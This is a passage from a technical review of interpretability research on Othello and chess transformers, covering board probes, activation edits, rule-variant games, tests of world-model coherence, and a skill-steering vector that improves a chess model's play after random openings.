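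This is the best evidence that the model's later layers can work from a description of the board alone, because almost nothing else about the latest position remains. But all these boards came from real games, so Baldwin did not test whether the method works for a board that is unreachable in many respects at once.

Baldwin's least successful edit involved an artificial feature, a player's preference for one corner of the board. In a new set of 5 million games, each player made the legal move nearest their favoured corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A model trained on these games made legal moves 99.8% of the time on similar games and 98.6% of the time on ordinary random ones. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy.

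Adding the probe's direction for a different corner never fully removed the original preference. The edit badly disrupted the model's internal board, which later layers repaired, and adding the direction more strongly made the model give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves. Some of the probe's accuracy came from the board itself, because a player who favours a corner has more discs near it. A similar probe reached 93% accuracy even in the model trained without any bias. An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that is nearly useless for editing, so the success of the disc edits was not guaranteed.

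### How much a successful edit establishes

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, interpret the edits as confirming that the model's representation of the board causally affects its predictions. The evidence supports this for the model trained on random games. It is less clear whether the evidence also shows that the model knows the rules of Othello.

Most of the edits test only how the model reads moves off the board, but two experiments interfere with how it updates the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped the disc there. They subtracted it for one flipped disc to make the model behave as if that flip had not happened. The error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a much weaker effect than editing the disc's colour had. Baldwin changed whose turn it was by adding a "black to play" direction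 after layer 1. The later layers then rebuilt the board from the other player's side, but imperfectly, and in one example the model gave two illegal moves the same probability as the legal ones. The model makes more mistakes when researchers interfere with the process that builds the board than when they replace part of the finished board.

Including an illegal move in the input list also takes the model off the game tree. *From States to Dynamics* did this with the standard model trained on random games and looked for traces of the illegal move in the activations after layer 5. After an illegal move, the activations tend to change less from one move to the next than they did before it. Given a random pair of one illegal and one legal move, a detector based on this difference identifies the illegal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't test whether the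 model's later predictions are legal, which would be hard to define because the rules don't specify which discs an illegal move flips.

A more basic limitation is that an unreachable edited board may still consist of ordinary local patterns. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from its square. In the example, C3 is legal because C3 is empty, D4 is black and E5 is white. That combination must occur in many of the 20 million training games, though it never occurs after a single move. The same holds for the other four moves. A model that relies on such local patterns should therefore do about as well on these unreachable boards as on reachable ones, which is roughly what Li and colleagues found.

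The unnatural cases are still useful, because a model that recognised whole positions, or used the number of black and white discs as a clue, could fail on them.

Another concern is that repeating the edit in every layer might raise the probability of the right moves directly, without the model computing them from the board, because the last layer's activations feed straight into the output. *MetaOthello*, which also edits all eight layers, warns that the method may intervene more than necessary. The other experiments mostly resolve this concern. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits confined to the last two layers had no effect, which is hard to explain if the edits act directly on the output. Baldwin also got nearly perfect results with a single edit in layer 4, which left the remaining layers to compute the new moves normally. The spillover from A1 to B2 also suggests that the model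 computes its moves from the edited board, since its mistake was exactly the one that board implied.

Repeated edits hide how strongly the model resists a change. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the model either still uses information from earlier layers or corrects its computation after a disturbance. The error of 0.06 was measured with the edit repeated at every step, so it doesn't show that a single edit would last.

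### Othello with different flipping rules

*MetaOthello* avoids some of these problems by changing the game instead of the activations. It trains models on variants of Othello whose move lists are often illegal in the standard game, so unusual boards arise from valid input and the model has to compute them from the moves. But because the model has trained on such boards, they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

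NoMidFlip starts from the same position as standard Othello and determines legal moves from the board in the same way, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in each row it outflanks. If black has a disc at one end of a row of three white discs and plays at the other end, standard Othello turns all three black, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle one white. When a row has only one or two outflanked discs, both games flip them all.

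DelFlank starts with the four discs spread out, allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, and removes outflanked discs from the board. Its starting position is unreachable in standard Othello because the four centre squares are never empty in that game. A third variant, Iago, keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The study trained models of the usual eight-layer design either on 20 million random games of one variant or on an equal mixture of two, with 20 million games of each. It scores them by

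α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where D measures how far one probability distribution is from another, P is the ideal prediction, Q is the model's and U is an even spread over all moves. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The model trained only on standard Othello scored 0.995. The one trained on a mixture with NoMidFlip scored 0.991 on standard games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games, so learning both sets of rules cost it very little.

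The study then trained a separate linear board probe for each game in a mixed model. The probes for standard Othello and NoMidFlip had nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical). The similarity between standard Othello and DelFlank was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation chosen to align the two. The same procedure raised the similarity between standard Othello and Iago from 0.03 to 0.98. Random directions reach 0.68 after such a rotation, so the aligned similarities are well above chance, but by less than they first appear.

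Editing a board in one game with the probe from another worked almost as well as using the matching probe. This is unsurprising for standard Othello and NoMidFlip, which share the test for a legal move, so one read-out can serve both. It is more surprising for DelFlank, which has a different test. The model apparently represents the board in much the same way whichever rules produced it, and then applies that game's rules. The study trained each model only once and edited all eight layers at a strength it had not fully tuned.

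Sometimes one list of moves is legal in two games and leads to a different board in each. The best prediction is then an average of the legal moves in both games, weighted by how likely each game is. The model trained on standard Othello and NoMidFlip handles this by keeping information about both boards and separately computing which game is being played. Its layers 5 to 8 contain an estimate of each game's probability, which is about 90% accurate.

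Pushing this estimate towards NoMidFlip in layer 5 made the predictions fit NoMidFlip better while hardly changing the internal board, even on squares where the two games' boards differ. Steering the small group of components that computes the estimate gave stronger evidence that the decoded board isn't the only thing that determines which moves this model treats as legal. Moves legal only in standard Othello initially received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

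The mixture with DelFlank gave a different result. On move sequences legal in both games, the layer-5 probe for the DelFlank board got only about 67% of the squares right, while the one for the standard board got about 99%. Random DelFlank games soon stop being legal in standard Othello. By the study's estimate, of 20 million such games, about 19,500 are legal in both games after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one after twelve. A longer sequence legal in both is therefore a valid DelFlank game of a kind the model has almost never seen.

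This doesn't make the model's predictions worse, since a long list of this kind almost certainly comes from a standard game, and the best prediction follows the standard rules. But the model therefore doesn't keep an accurate DelFlank board for every valid DelFlank game, even though it predicts DelFlank moves almost perfectly in typical ones. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board in layer 5 to 77%. This recovered part of the missing board, but about a quarter of the squares were still wrong.

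## Forced detours and different routes to the same Othello board

Interventions bypass the step in which a model updates the board after each move. Vafa and colleagues included this step by giving models only valid move lists. They tested the two models that Li and colleagues had trained, comparing each model's predictions after different move sequences that led to the same board. They also made each model continue playing after legal moves it had not chosen. The model trained on random games did almost perfectly on both tests. The model trained on championship games did very badly, although comparing predictions across move sequences is partly unfair to any model of human play.

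### Why a legal next move proves little

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered a game completely if, after every possible move list, it gives some probability to each legal move and none to anything else. They use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to illustrate that a model can be very nearly right about next moves and still have recovered almost nothing about the game.

Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is legal whenever its column has room. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model ignores the moves and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With n = 1,000, a column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs and is full at only one of those 1,001 counts. All seven columns therefore have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or about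 99.3%, of the possible states, and any move the model makes in those states is legal. The model scores above 99% on the usual test even though it doesn't track how many discs are in each column.

Exposing such a model requires looking further ahead. Suppose the first column holds 998 discs on one board and 990 on another. Every column is open on both boards, but playing the first column three times in a row is legal only on the board with 990. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that a separating sequence like this exists for any two states that really differ. Vafa and colleagues base their measures on such sequences.

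Othello is a milder case, because flipping one disc changes about two legal moves on average. But the test on which the championship model had a 5.17% error rate still requires the model to predict only one legal move.

### Two routes to one board

Two move sequences that lead to the same board with the same player to move have the same legal continuations. *Sequence compression* measures whether a model treats two such sequences alike. *Sequence distinction* measures whether it tells apart sequences that lead to different boards.

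Both measures need a rule for when a model accepts a continuation, because a neural network gives every move at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its moves gets a probability above 0.01. To measure compression, they simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of the games reach, through move lists s₁ and s₂. They sample 30 continuations from the model after s₁, each running to the end of the game, and check whether the model also accepts them after s₂. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise. The compression precision is the average score across pairs.

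The distinction test uses two different boards that occur at the same move number in the simulated games, reached by move sequences s₁ and s₂. Recall is the share of continuations legal on the first board and illegal on the second that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂ that are in fact legal on the first board and illegal on the second. Each test was run 1,000 times.

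| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues overstate the case when they write that existing measures miss this difference and show the two models performing similarly. Li and colleagues had already found a large gap between them in both illegal moves and probe accuracy.

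The 1% threshold also makes the championship model's 0.00 look worse than it is. In a position with ten legal moves, the synthetic model gives each legal move a probability of about 10% and illegal moves almost none, so a small difference between its predictions after two routes rarely changes which moves are above the threshold. A model of human play spreads its probability much less evenly, and some moves will have probabilities near 1%. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves each involve 1,500 probabilities. If one in 200 of those fell below the threshold after the other route, a pair would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

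In their Manhattan experiment, Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the random-walk model's compression precision from 0.46 to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. They give no figures for different thresholds in Othello.

A more basic objection is that the route to a board can carry information about the players. In a tournament game, an unusual move order may suggest a weaker player, or one who likes a particular opening, and that player may continue differently from one who took the standard route. The best prediction of a human's next move can therefore depend on the route as well as the board. Baldwin's artificial players, for example, each have a favourite corner. Two routes to the same board can suggest different favourite corners, so a model that ignored the route would predict the next move less accurately.

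Distinction recall has a related problem. A perfect predictor of expert play would give less than 1% probability to legal moves that experts never make, so it would reject many legal continuations and score badly.

These problems don't affect the synthetic model. When players choose at random, the probabilities for the next move depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so the model's predictions should be identical for both routes. However, its score of 0.98 comes from fairly easy cases. Random games diverge quickly, so a board shared by two of 1,000 games almost always comes from the opening, when the model has had few flips to track.

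### Legal moves the model did not choose

Detours avoid these problems because they test only whether moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let the model play both sides, taking its most probable move each turn, but with a fixed probability they replace that move with another legal one. Random detours use a randomly chosen legal move, and adversarial detours use the legal move that the model ranks lowest. The table gives the percentage of games that stay valid throughout.

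| Model and detour type | 0% of moves replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship, adversarial | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The published standard errors imply about 100 games per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

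The championship model does poorly even in the 1% column. At that rate, a 60-move game has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of containing no detour, and games without a detour are always valid. Of the other 45 games in every hundred, only about 11 stay valid with random detours, so a single forced move is usually enough to make the model play an illegal move before the game ends.

This model makes only legal moves in undisturbed games, but 5.17% of its top choices are illegal on tournament games. If errors were independent from move to move, that rate would leave only about 4% of 60-move games valid. Li and colleagues measured it on games between people, who often made moves that the model would not have ranked first. In an undisturbed game, every move is the model's top choice, so the game probably stays close to the lines it predicts best.

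The undisturbed test may also include very few distinct games. A model that always takes its top move plays the same game every time it starts from the same position. In the Manhattan version of the test, each trip had its own origin and destination, but Othello always starts from the same board. Vafa and colleagues don't state what opening moves, if any, they supplied. If they supplied none, the 100% comes from the same game repeated.

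When random detours replace a tenth of the moves, 5% of games stay valid. The model still makes about 54 of the 60 moves itself, and by the same arithmetic, about 6% of such games would stay valid at its usual error rate on ordinary tournament games. Its error rate per move is therefore about the same as usual, and the percentage of valid games is low because a single mistake invalidates a game. More frequent detours do make the model worse. When they replace half the moves, it makes only 30, and 20% of games should stay valid at its usual error rate. Only 1% do, which corresponds to an illegal choice on about 14% of its moves. This estimate is rough because it rests on about one valid game in a hundred.

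Information in the route doesn't justify these mistakes, because legality depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Detours may make the players look weak or eccentric, but such players still make legal moves, so a good predictor of human play should never rank an illegal move first. The test can't establish whether the model updated its internal board wrongly or misread a correct one, because Vafa and colleagues did not decode the board during these games.

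Detours are a much easier test for the synthetic model. It trained on random legal moves, so replacing half of its choices with random ones makes a game more like its training games. A random player would choose even the legal move the model ranks lowest as often as any other. The model's high scores show that it can still make legal moves after ones it ranks low, but they don't show how it would handle a kind of play missing from its training.

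The model also does slightly worse than expected. Across the eight conditions with detours, about 18 of 800 games contain an illegal move, while an error rate of 0.01% per move would produce about four such games.

The model in *From States to Dynamics* does even worse when it samples moves in proportion to their probability instead of always taking the most probable one. Of the 1,000 games it generated this way, 885 were legal from start to finish.

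### What the successful model keeps

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that models trained on random games often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. They took a model trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to output the full board after each move list. During fine-tuning, they measured how often the predicted board was exactly right and how often it implied the right set of legal moves. The predicted board was often wrong but still implied the right legal moves.

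This is weaker evidence about Othello transformers than it first appears. The paper's caption attributes the result to Mamba models, which carry a running summary from move to move instead of using attention. Getting all 64 squares right is also a demanding standard. In *From States to Dynamics*, a linear probe on the standard Othello transformer classified 99.4% of squares correctly, but if its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only about two-thirds of the time. Some wrong squares also leave the legal moves unchanged by chance, so the natural comparison is with boards that contain the same number of random errors, which the paper does not report.

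A second experiment does include a transformer. Vafa and colleagues give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the transformer on 100 labelled move lists. They check which labels it gives to other move lists, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. If the transformer generalises by board, two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, while move lists that lead to different boards should get matching labels only by chance.

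They score how well the model separates different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. All five types of network they tested scored higher on pairs with different legal moves, and they infer that the models tend to group boards by their legal moves.

The gap explains very little of the transformer's confusion between boards. The transformer scored 0.624 over all pairs of different boards, almost the same as on pairs with different legal moves, so pairs that share their legal moves must make up about 1% of the total or less. Nearly all of the pairs that the model fails to separate therefore have different legal moves.

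A network also scores higher on this measure if it treats each board as unrelated to the others. Two boards that differ by one disc get independent labels, but a model that represents the board square by square would tend to label them alike. This may be why an untrained transformer scored 0.843, well above the trained one.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the trained transformer encodes much more about the board than the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output whether black or white had more discs, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the Othello training. In a close game, the answer depends on the colours of nearly all the discs, including those that have no effect on the next move.

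*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* suggests two reasons why a model might represent a square that has no effect on the current legal moves, even though predicting the next move doesn't directly require it. The square may matter a few moves later, so storing its state in advance can help. The parts of the network that represent the square when it matters may also keep representing it when it doesn't. If this theory is right, the model should represent currently irrelevant squares less accurately than relevant ones, but still better than chance. The results for a transformer trained on random games fit both predictions. A square's effect on the legal moves therefore seems to influence how accurately the model represents it, but not whether the model represents it at all.

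### Many local rules

One would expect a model that assembles the board from separate clues to get a few squares wrong. The 2024 interim report that described the rule about A4 proposes that the Othello model generally works this way. It describes the model as a "bag of heuristics" that combines many independent rules, each covering a small area, rather than using a compact procedure to update the board.

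Besides the A4 rule itself, the main evidence in the report comes from a probe applied after every layer, which shows that the model's estimate for a square often rises and falls before it settles. This would be expected if the model were adding up rules that are usually right and sometimes wrong. The report also identifies neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played. The move number is not part of Othello's rules, but it helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

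The team describe the bag of heuristics as their best guess, and say they can't rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm. They traced only one example of a rule for disc colour in detail. The rising and falling estimates are also hard to interpret, because the team trained the probe on layer 6 and applied it to all the other layers, which may store the board somewhat differently.

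Singh and colleagues later tested the local rules for legal moves more directly. They chose a square and a pattern of discs that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons that their decision trees linked to that pattern. They counted how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, this happened in 7.7% of positions where the chosen pattern made the move legal and 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did.

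The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in more than nine out of ten positions, the move kept more than 1% of its probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms. They also cite 2025 work that found circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from move to move across the whole board. A list of small local rules would not include such circuits.

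More evidence against a collection of unconnected parts comes from Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each square and state, 192 in all. Their probe builds every score from shared components:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(h) f_c

Here r_s is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for its state (mine, yours or empty), and M(h) is a matrix computed from the activations h. They found that the square vectors reflect the board's geometry and that they could recover the ordinary probe's directions from these components. This suggests that the model stores the board in one connected system.

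In *From States to Dynamics*, a probe of this type had 58% as many parameters as the ordinary one and was almost as accurate, at 99.2% against 99.4%. But a good part of that saving does not depend on sharing, because only the differences between the three scores for a square matter, and two numbers are enough to represent them. Shared storage is also compatible with local rules. Lee and colleagues studied how the model stores the board, and many separate rules could produce results stored in the same form.

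A model that uses local rules could still handle unfamiliar boards, because a complete set of patterns for legal moves would work on any board. How well it handles unusual positions depends on whether any rules are missing.

Training on random games makes it unlikely that the move read-out is missing many patterns of outflanked discs. For example, a move in a corner can outflank between one and six discs in each of three directions, which gives 18 patterns to learn. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion positions, enough for even the longer patterns to appear many times. A new random game, with or without detours, mostly contains new combinations of patterns the model has already learned.

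The model's rules for updating the board are more likely to have gaps, because it computes the boards after all the moves in parallel. It can't use the finished board after move 30 to compute the board after move 31, so its rules for move 31 must rely on partly finished information about earlier moves. For example, the A4 rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4.

Training pushes the model to correct errors that are common in the training games, but it may never learn to correct an error that arises only after an unusual series of flips. The model then keeps the wrong value for that square, which leads to an illegal move only if the legality of its chosen move depends on the square. Such a model would play random games almost perfectly and still fail after certain rare sequences. The interim report suggests that the 0.01% of top choices that are illegal may be such cases, but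 it does not test this.

Local rules could also explain the championship model's collapse. A model trained on expert games may learn rules that can fail after moves experts avoid, because those games contain few examples that would correct them. This is a guess, since the only direct evidence for local rules comes from the synthetic model.

The detour tests were not designed to find rare gaps in the synthetic model. Random detours produce ordinary random play, and about 100 games per condition would probably miss a sequence that exposes a gap only once in a million games. Adversarial detours choose the move the model ranks lowest at each step, without looking ahead, so only by chance would they build up a series of flips that exposes a gap.

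## A chess model after random openings, and the skill vector

Karvonen's chess models, like the championship Othello model, learned from games between people, and they also do much worse when a game departs from how people play. After 20 random opening moves, the larger model's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish falls from about 70% to 17%. Karvonen recovered half the loss by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector contains no information about the position, so the model must already have been able to play better than it did.

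### Two models trained on human games

Karvonen suspected that the human Othello model had trained on too few games, and he turned to chess to test this because billions of human games are available. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), his first blog post on the project, says he was also curious how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, could play chess at about 1800 Elo.

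He trained his two models on the same 16 million Lichess games. The smaller has eight layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. They take up to 1,023 characters of a game record and predict the next character from a vocabulary of 32. To play Nf3, a model has to produce N, f and 3 in turn, and one wrong character can make the move illegal. 99.6% of the smaller model's moves and 99.8% of the larger model's are legal.

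Ordinary games already take the models beyond their training data. In a sample of 100 games, all had departed from every training game by the tenth turn. A random opening is unusual because its moves have no purpose and leave pieces where even poor players seldom put them, not just because the position is new.

### The drop after 20 random moves

In the random-opening test, the model and Stockfish level 0 take over after 20 random legal moves, presumably ten by each side. The model receives these moves as part of the game record and has to infer the board from them. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Karvonen stopped games at turn 90 because longer records don't fit into the model's input. If Stockfish evaluated one side as more than a pawn ahead at that point, that side got the win.

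Over 5,000 games from each kind of start, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7% and the smaller one's from 49.6% to 15.7%. The Elo formula converts a win rate p into a rating difference:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

By this formula, the larger model drops from about 144 points above Stockfish level 0 to about 279 below it. The smaller model drops from roughly equal to Stockfish level 0 to about 292 points below it.

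One explanation is that the model can no longer play competently. It may lose track of the board after moves unlike those in training, or it may track the board correctly but be unable to choose good moves in such a position.

Karvonen proposes another explanation in his second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*. Players who open with ten pointless moves each are probably weak, so a model trained to predict human moves should expect more weak moves. He compares this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. GPT-3 could identify such questions when prompted to flag them, so its nonsense answers didn't prove that it had failed to recognise them.

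The two explanations correspond to different parts of an ideal prediction. If s is the player's skill, and the next move depends only on skill and the position, then

P(move | game so far) = Σₛ P(s | game so far) × P(move | position, s)

The first factor is an estimate of how good the player is, and the second is what a player of that standard would do. Random moves change the first factor very quickly. If weak players make a certain kind of bad move five times as often as strong ones, four such moves multiply the odds that the player is weak by 5⁴, or 625. A model that has learned this will predict weak play even if its second factor is perfect. If the model had lost competence, the error would be in the second factor.

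The larger model is much stronger from the normal start, but its advantage nearly disappears after random openings. This fits Karvonen's explanation, since one would expect similar win rates if both models were imitating equally weak players. But two models that had lost track of the game might also have similar win rates, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Do random openings distort the contest?

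A third possibility is that random moves sometimes leave one side with a lost position before the players take over. The result would then depend less on skill, which would pull every win rate towards 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because both models fell far below 50%, but it could make 69.6% an unfair target for a model that starts from a random position.

A reader raised this objection in an online discussion, and Karvonen responded with an informal control in which Stockfish played against itself at different levels. Each figure comes from 5,000 games, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

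| Random moves before play | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

The stronger side did no worse after 20 random moves, and in the second pairing it did better than usual. Karvonen had no firm explanation for the improvement. The stronger side always played White, and a disordered position may favour whoever moves first. He also allowed only 0.01 seconds per move in these pairings, while the model's opponent could search 100,000 positions per move.

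The control, a match between two versions of Stockfish, makes it unlikely that random openings simply even out the results. But a position with many undefended pieces may favor a program that searches over one that plays by pattern, even if the latter tracks every piece correctly. The control can't detect this effect because both of its players receive the current position and search from it. A better comparison would be a human amateur, or a network that receives the position directly but doesn't search.

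### How the skill vector works

To test his explanation, Karvonen tried to change the model's estimate of the players' skill while leaving the moves alone. He ran the model on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and recorded its activations between turns 25 and 35. For each layer, he averaged the activations over each group and subtracted:

v = (average over strong games) − (average over weak games)

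The subtraction approximately cancels anything that strong and weak games have in common, leaving a vector of 512 numbers that points from weak games towards strong ones. During play, he adds α times this vector to the activations at selected layers, as in the linear edits of an Othello board. A positive α pushes the model towards strong play and a negative one towards weak play. Since the vector is the same for every game, he can build it into a layer's bias, a set of constants that the layer already adds to its output. The edit then acts on every character in the game record and takes no extra computing time.

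Pushes towards strong play worked best with α = 0.1, applied at layers 4 to 7 of the smaller model and layers 11 to 15 of the larger one. These pushes are larger than they look, because Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, sums the activations at all of White's moves from about turn 25 onwards and divides by the number of games, not the number of moves. If he used the vectors in this form, and each game supplied ten or more such moves, the edit adds at least the full average difference between strong and weak games at each chosen layer. A much larger push makes the model produce illegal moves and random characters.

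He made a second vector by training a linear probe to tell strong players from weak ones, then subtracting its "weak" direction from its "strong" one. After random openings, this vector raised the larger model's win rate to 42.2%, close to the 43.2% reached with averaged activations. The smaller model reached 24.7%, well short of its 31.3% with averaged activations. The larger model's improvement therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of finding the direction.

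### What the edit recovers

The main results use the vector made from averaged activations, with 5,000 games in each condition.

| Model and start | No edit | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, standard start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

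After a random opening, the larger model loses 52.9 percentage points, and the edit restores 26.5 of them, or 50%. The smaller model loses 33.9 points and recovers 15.6, or 46%. In Elo terms, both models recover about 55% of their loss. Karvonen suggests that the larger model gains more because it has more unused ability. That fits its larger absolute gain, but the two models recover nearly the same share of their losses.

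These fractions compare an edited model after a random opening with an unedited one from the standard start. The edit also helps slightly from the standard start, so it's fairer to apply it in both cases. The larger model then scores 72.3% from the standard start and 43.2% after a random opening, a gap of 29.1 points, or 55% of the original gap. The smaller model's gap is 23.5 points, or 69% of the original.

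Karvonen thinks the gain from the standard start is small because the average player in the training data is rated 1,690, which is above the models' own level. A model that already imitates players better than itself has little to gain from a push towards still better ones. The small gains may also be partly luck, because he reports the best result for each condition from a partial search over layers and strengths. With 5,000 games, the standard error of each win rate is at most 0.7 points, so luck could account for part of a 2.7-point gain but not for a 26.5-point gain.

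In games from the standard start, pushing the models towards weak play lowers their win rates to 11.9% and 5.5%, below what they score after random openings. Imitating weak players can therefore reduce the win rate at least as much as random openings do. The decline is weaker evidence than the improvement, though, because many ways of disturbing a network would make it play badly. Karvonen doesn't report a control with a random vector of the same length. Such a vector might well lower the win rate too, but would be unlikely to raise it from 17% to 43%.

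The edit could also work for a reason other than skill. By turn 25, strong and weak players' games have reached different kinds of position, from different openings and with different numbers of pieces left. The vector may contain some of these differences as well as an estimate of the players' skill, so adding it after a random opening might help partly by moving the activations back towards those of an ordinary, well-played game.

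### The evidence from the Elo probe

Karvonen looked for the skill estimate directly with a linear probe. He first trained one to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Most games in the data involve players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close.

He then gave the probe the easier task of deciding whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller. It scored about 70% on untrained networks, so part of the accuracy comes from simple features of the text that even an untrained network preserves. The probe did best on the final layer of each model, while the internal board was clearest in somewhat earlier layers. Karvonen infers that the model computes the board and some candidate moves,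 separately estimates skill, and then uses that estimate in selecting a move.

After random openings, the probe classified White as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games. His explanation predicts this, but the result doesn't exclude the other explanation, because a model could correctly represent the players as weak and also stop representing the board accurately.

The probe also classifies every game as "weak" or "strong", even one that resembles neither group. Karvonen trained it on games by real people, none of whom moved at random, so its 90.5% accuracy may not hold for games with random openings. The activations after a random opening might fall on the "weak" side of the boundary without affecting later layers in the same way as activations from a weak player's game.

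Even if the classification is right, "below 1550" covers too wide a range to explain the size of the decline. A win rate of 16.7% implies a strength of about 1020 on the scale that puts Stockfish level 0 at 1300, whereas a player rated 1500 on that scale would beat Stockfish level 0 most of the time. Lichess ratings use a different scale and probably give higher numbers for the same strength, which narrows the discrepancy by an unknown amount. To test much more strictly whether the inference explains the whole loss, a probe could estimate a specific rating for these games, and the model's win rate could then be compared with how players at that rating score against Stockfish.

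### Winning and playing legally

Win rate doesn't measure how often a model makes illegal moves. As with the Othello detours, estimating that the players are weak shouldn't lead a model to predict illegal moves, so a rise in illegal moves after a random opening would be much clearer evidence of lost competence than a lower win rate.

Karvonen checked that more than 98% of the models' moves were still legal under the skill edit. He did not compare the legal-move rate after random openings with and without the edit, so his results don't show whether the vector changes that rate. Separate experiments examine the models' illegal moves after random openings.

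The 98% limit is also loose. If a model makes 40 moves in a game and each has a 98% chance of being legal, only about 45% of games will contain no illegal move, compared with 92% at the larger model's normal rate of 99.8%. The effect on the win rate depends on what happens after an illegal move, which the paper doesn't specify. If such a move loses the game, a stronger push could improve the model's choice of moves and still lower its win rate by making more of them illegal.

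To score 43% against Stockfish level 0, the edited model must follow the position fairly well in many of these games. The edit adds the same 512 numbers at every character, so the model has to work out from the move list where a knight went during the random opening.

### The half that the edit does not recover

*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* does not establish why the edit restores only about half of the performance. The models may generalise poorly to games so different from their training data, or they may have more ability that a better edit would bring out.

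The edit is crude because it adds the same vector regardless of the position or how weak the players already seem. Karvonen also has to keep the vector small enough that the model doesn't produce gibberish. He made it from the middle of ordinary games, so it may not point in quite the right direction for the activations that a random opening produces. If these are the main problems, a more precise edit should recover most of the rest.

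But there are good reasons to expect some real loss. The model has to update its internal board through 20 moves that follow none of the usual patterns, and any error may persist for the rest of the game. Karvonen's best probe of the internal board got 99.6% of squares right in ordinary games, but he doesn't report its accuracy after random openings.

The model could also represent the board perfectly but lack examples of strong play in such positions, because strong players almost never reach them. Even if the edit makes the later layers process the position as if an expert were to move, nothing in the training games shows what an expert would do with a king in the centre and half the pieces undefended. This would make the moves worse without making them illegal. Decoding the model's board representation in the same games would help to distinguish this explanation from an error in that representation.

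### Later work on skill in chess models

Later studies of skill in chess models don't repeat the random-opening test. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) cite Karvonen's skill edit in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, but the edits they test on their own 12-layer model change the pieces on its internal board. The closest evidence comes from the Maia models, which are trained to predict human moves and receive the player's rating as an input. Researchers can therefore change the assumed skill exactly, without finding it in the activations.

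In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 on more than a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting, so Maia-2 still represents a threat when it plays like a beginner, even if its move doesn't address it.

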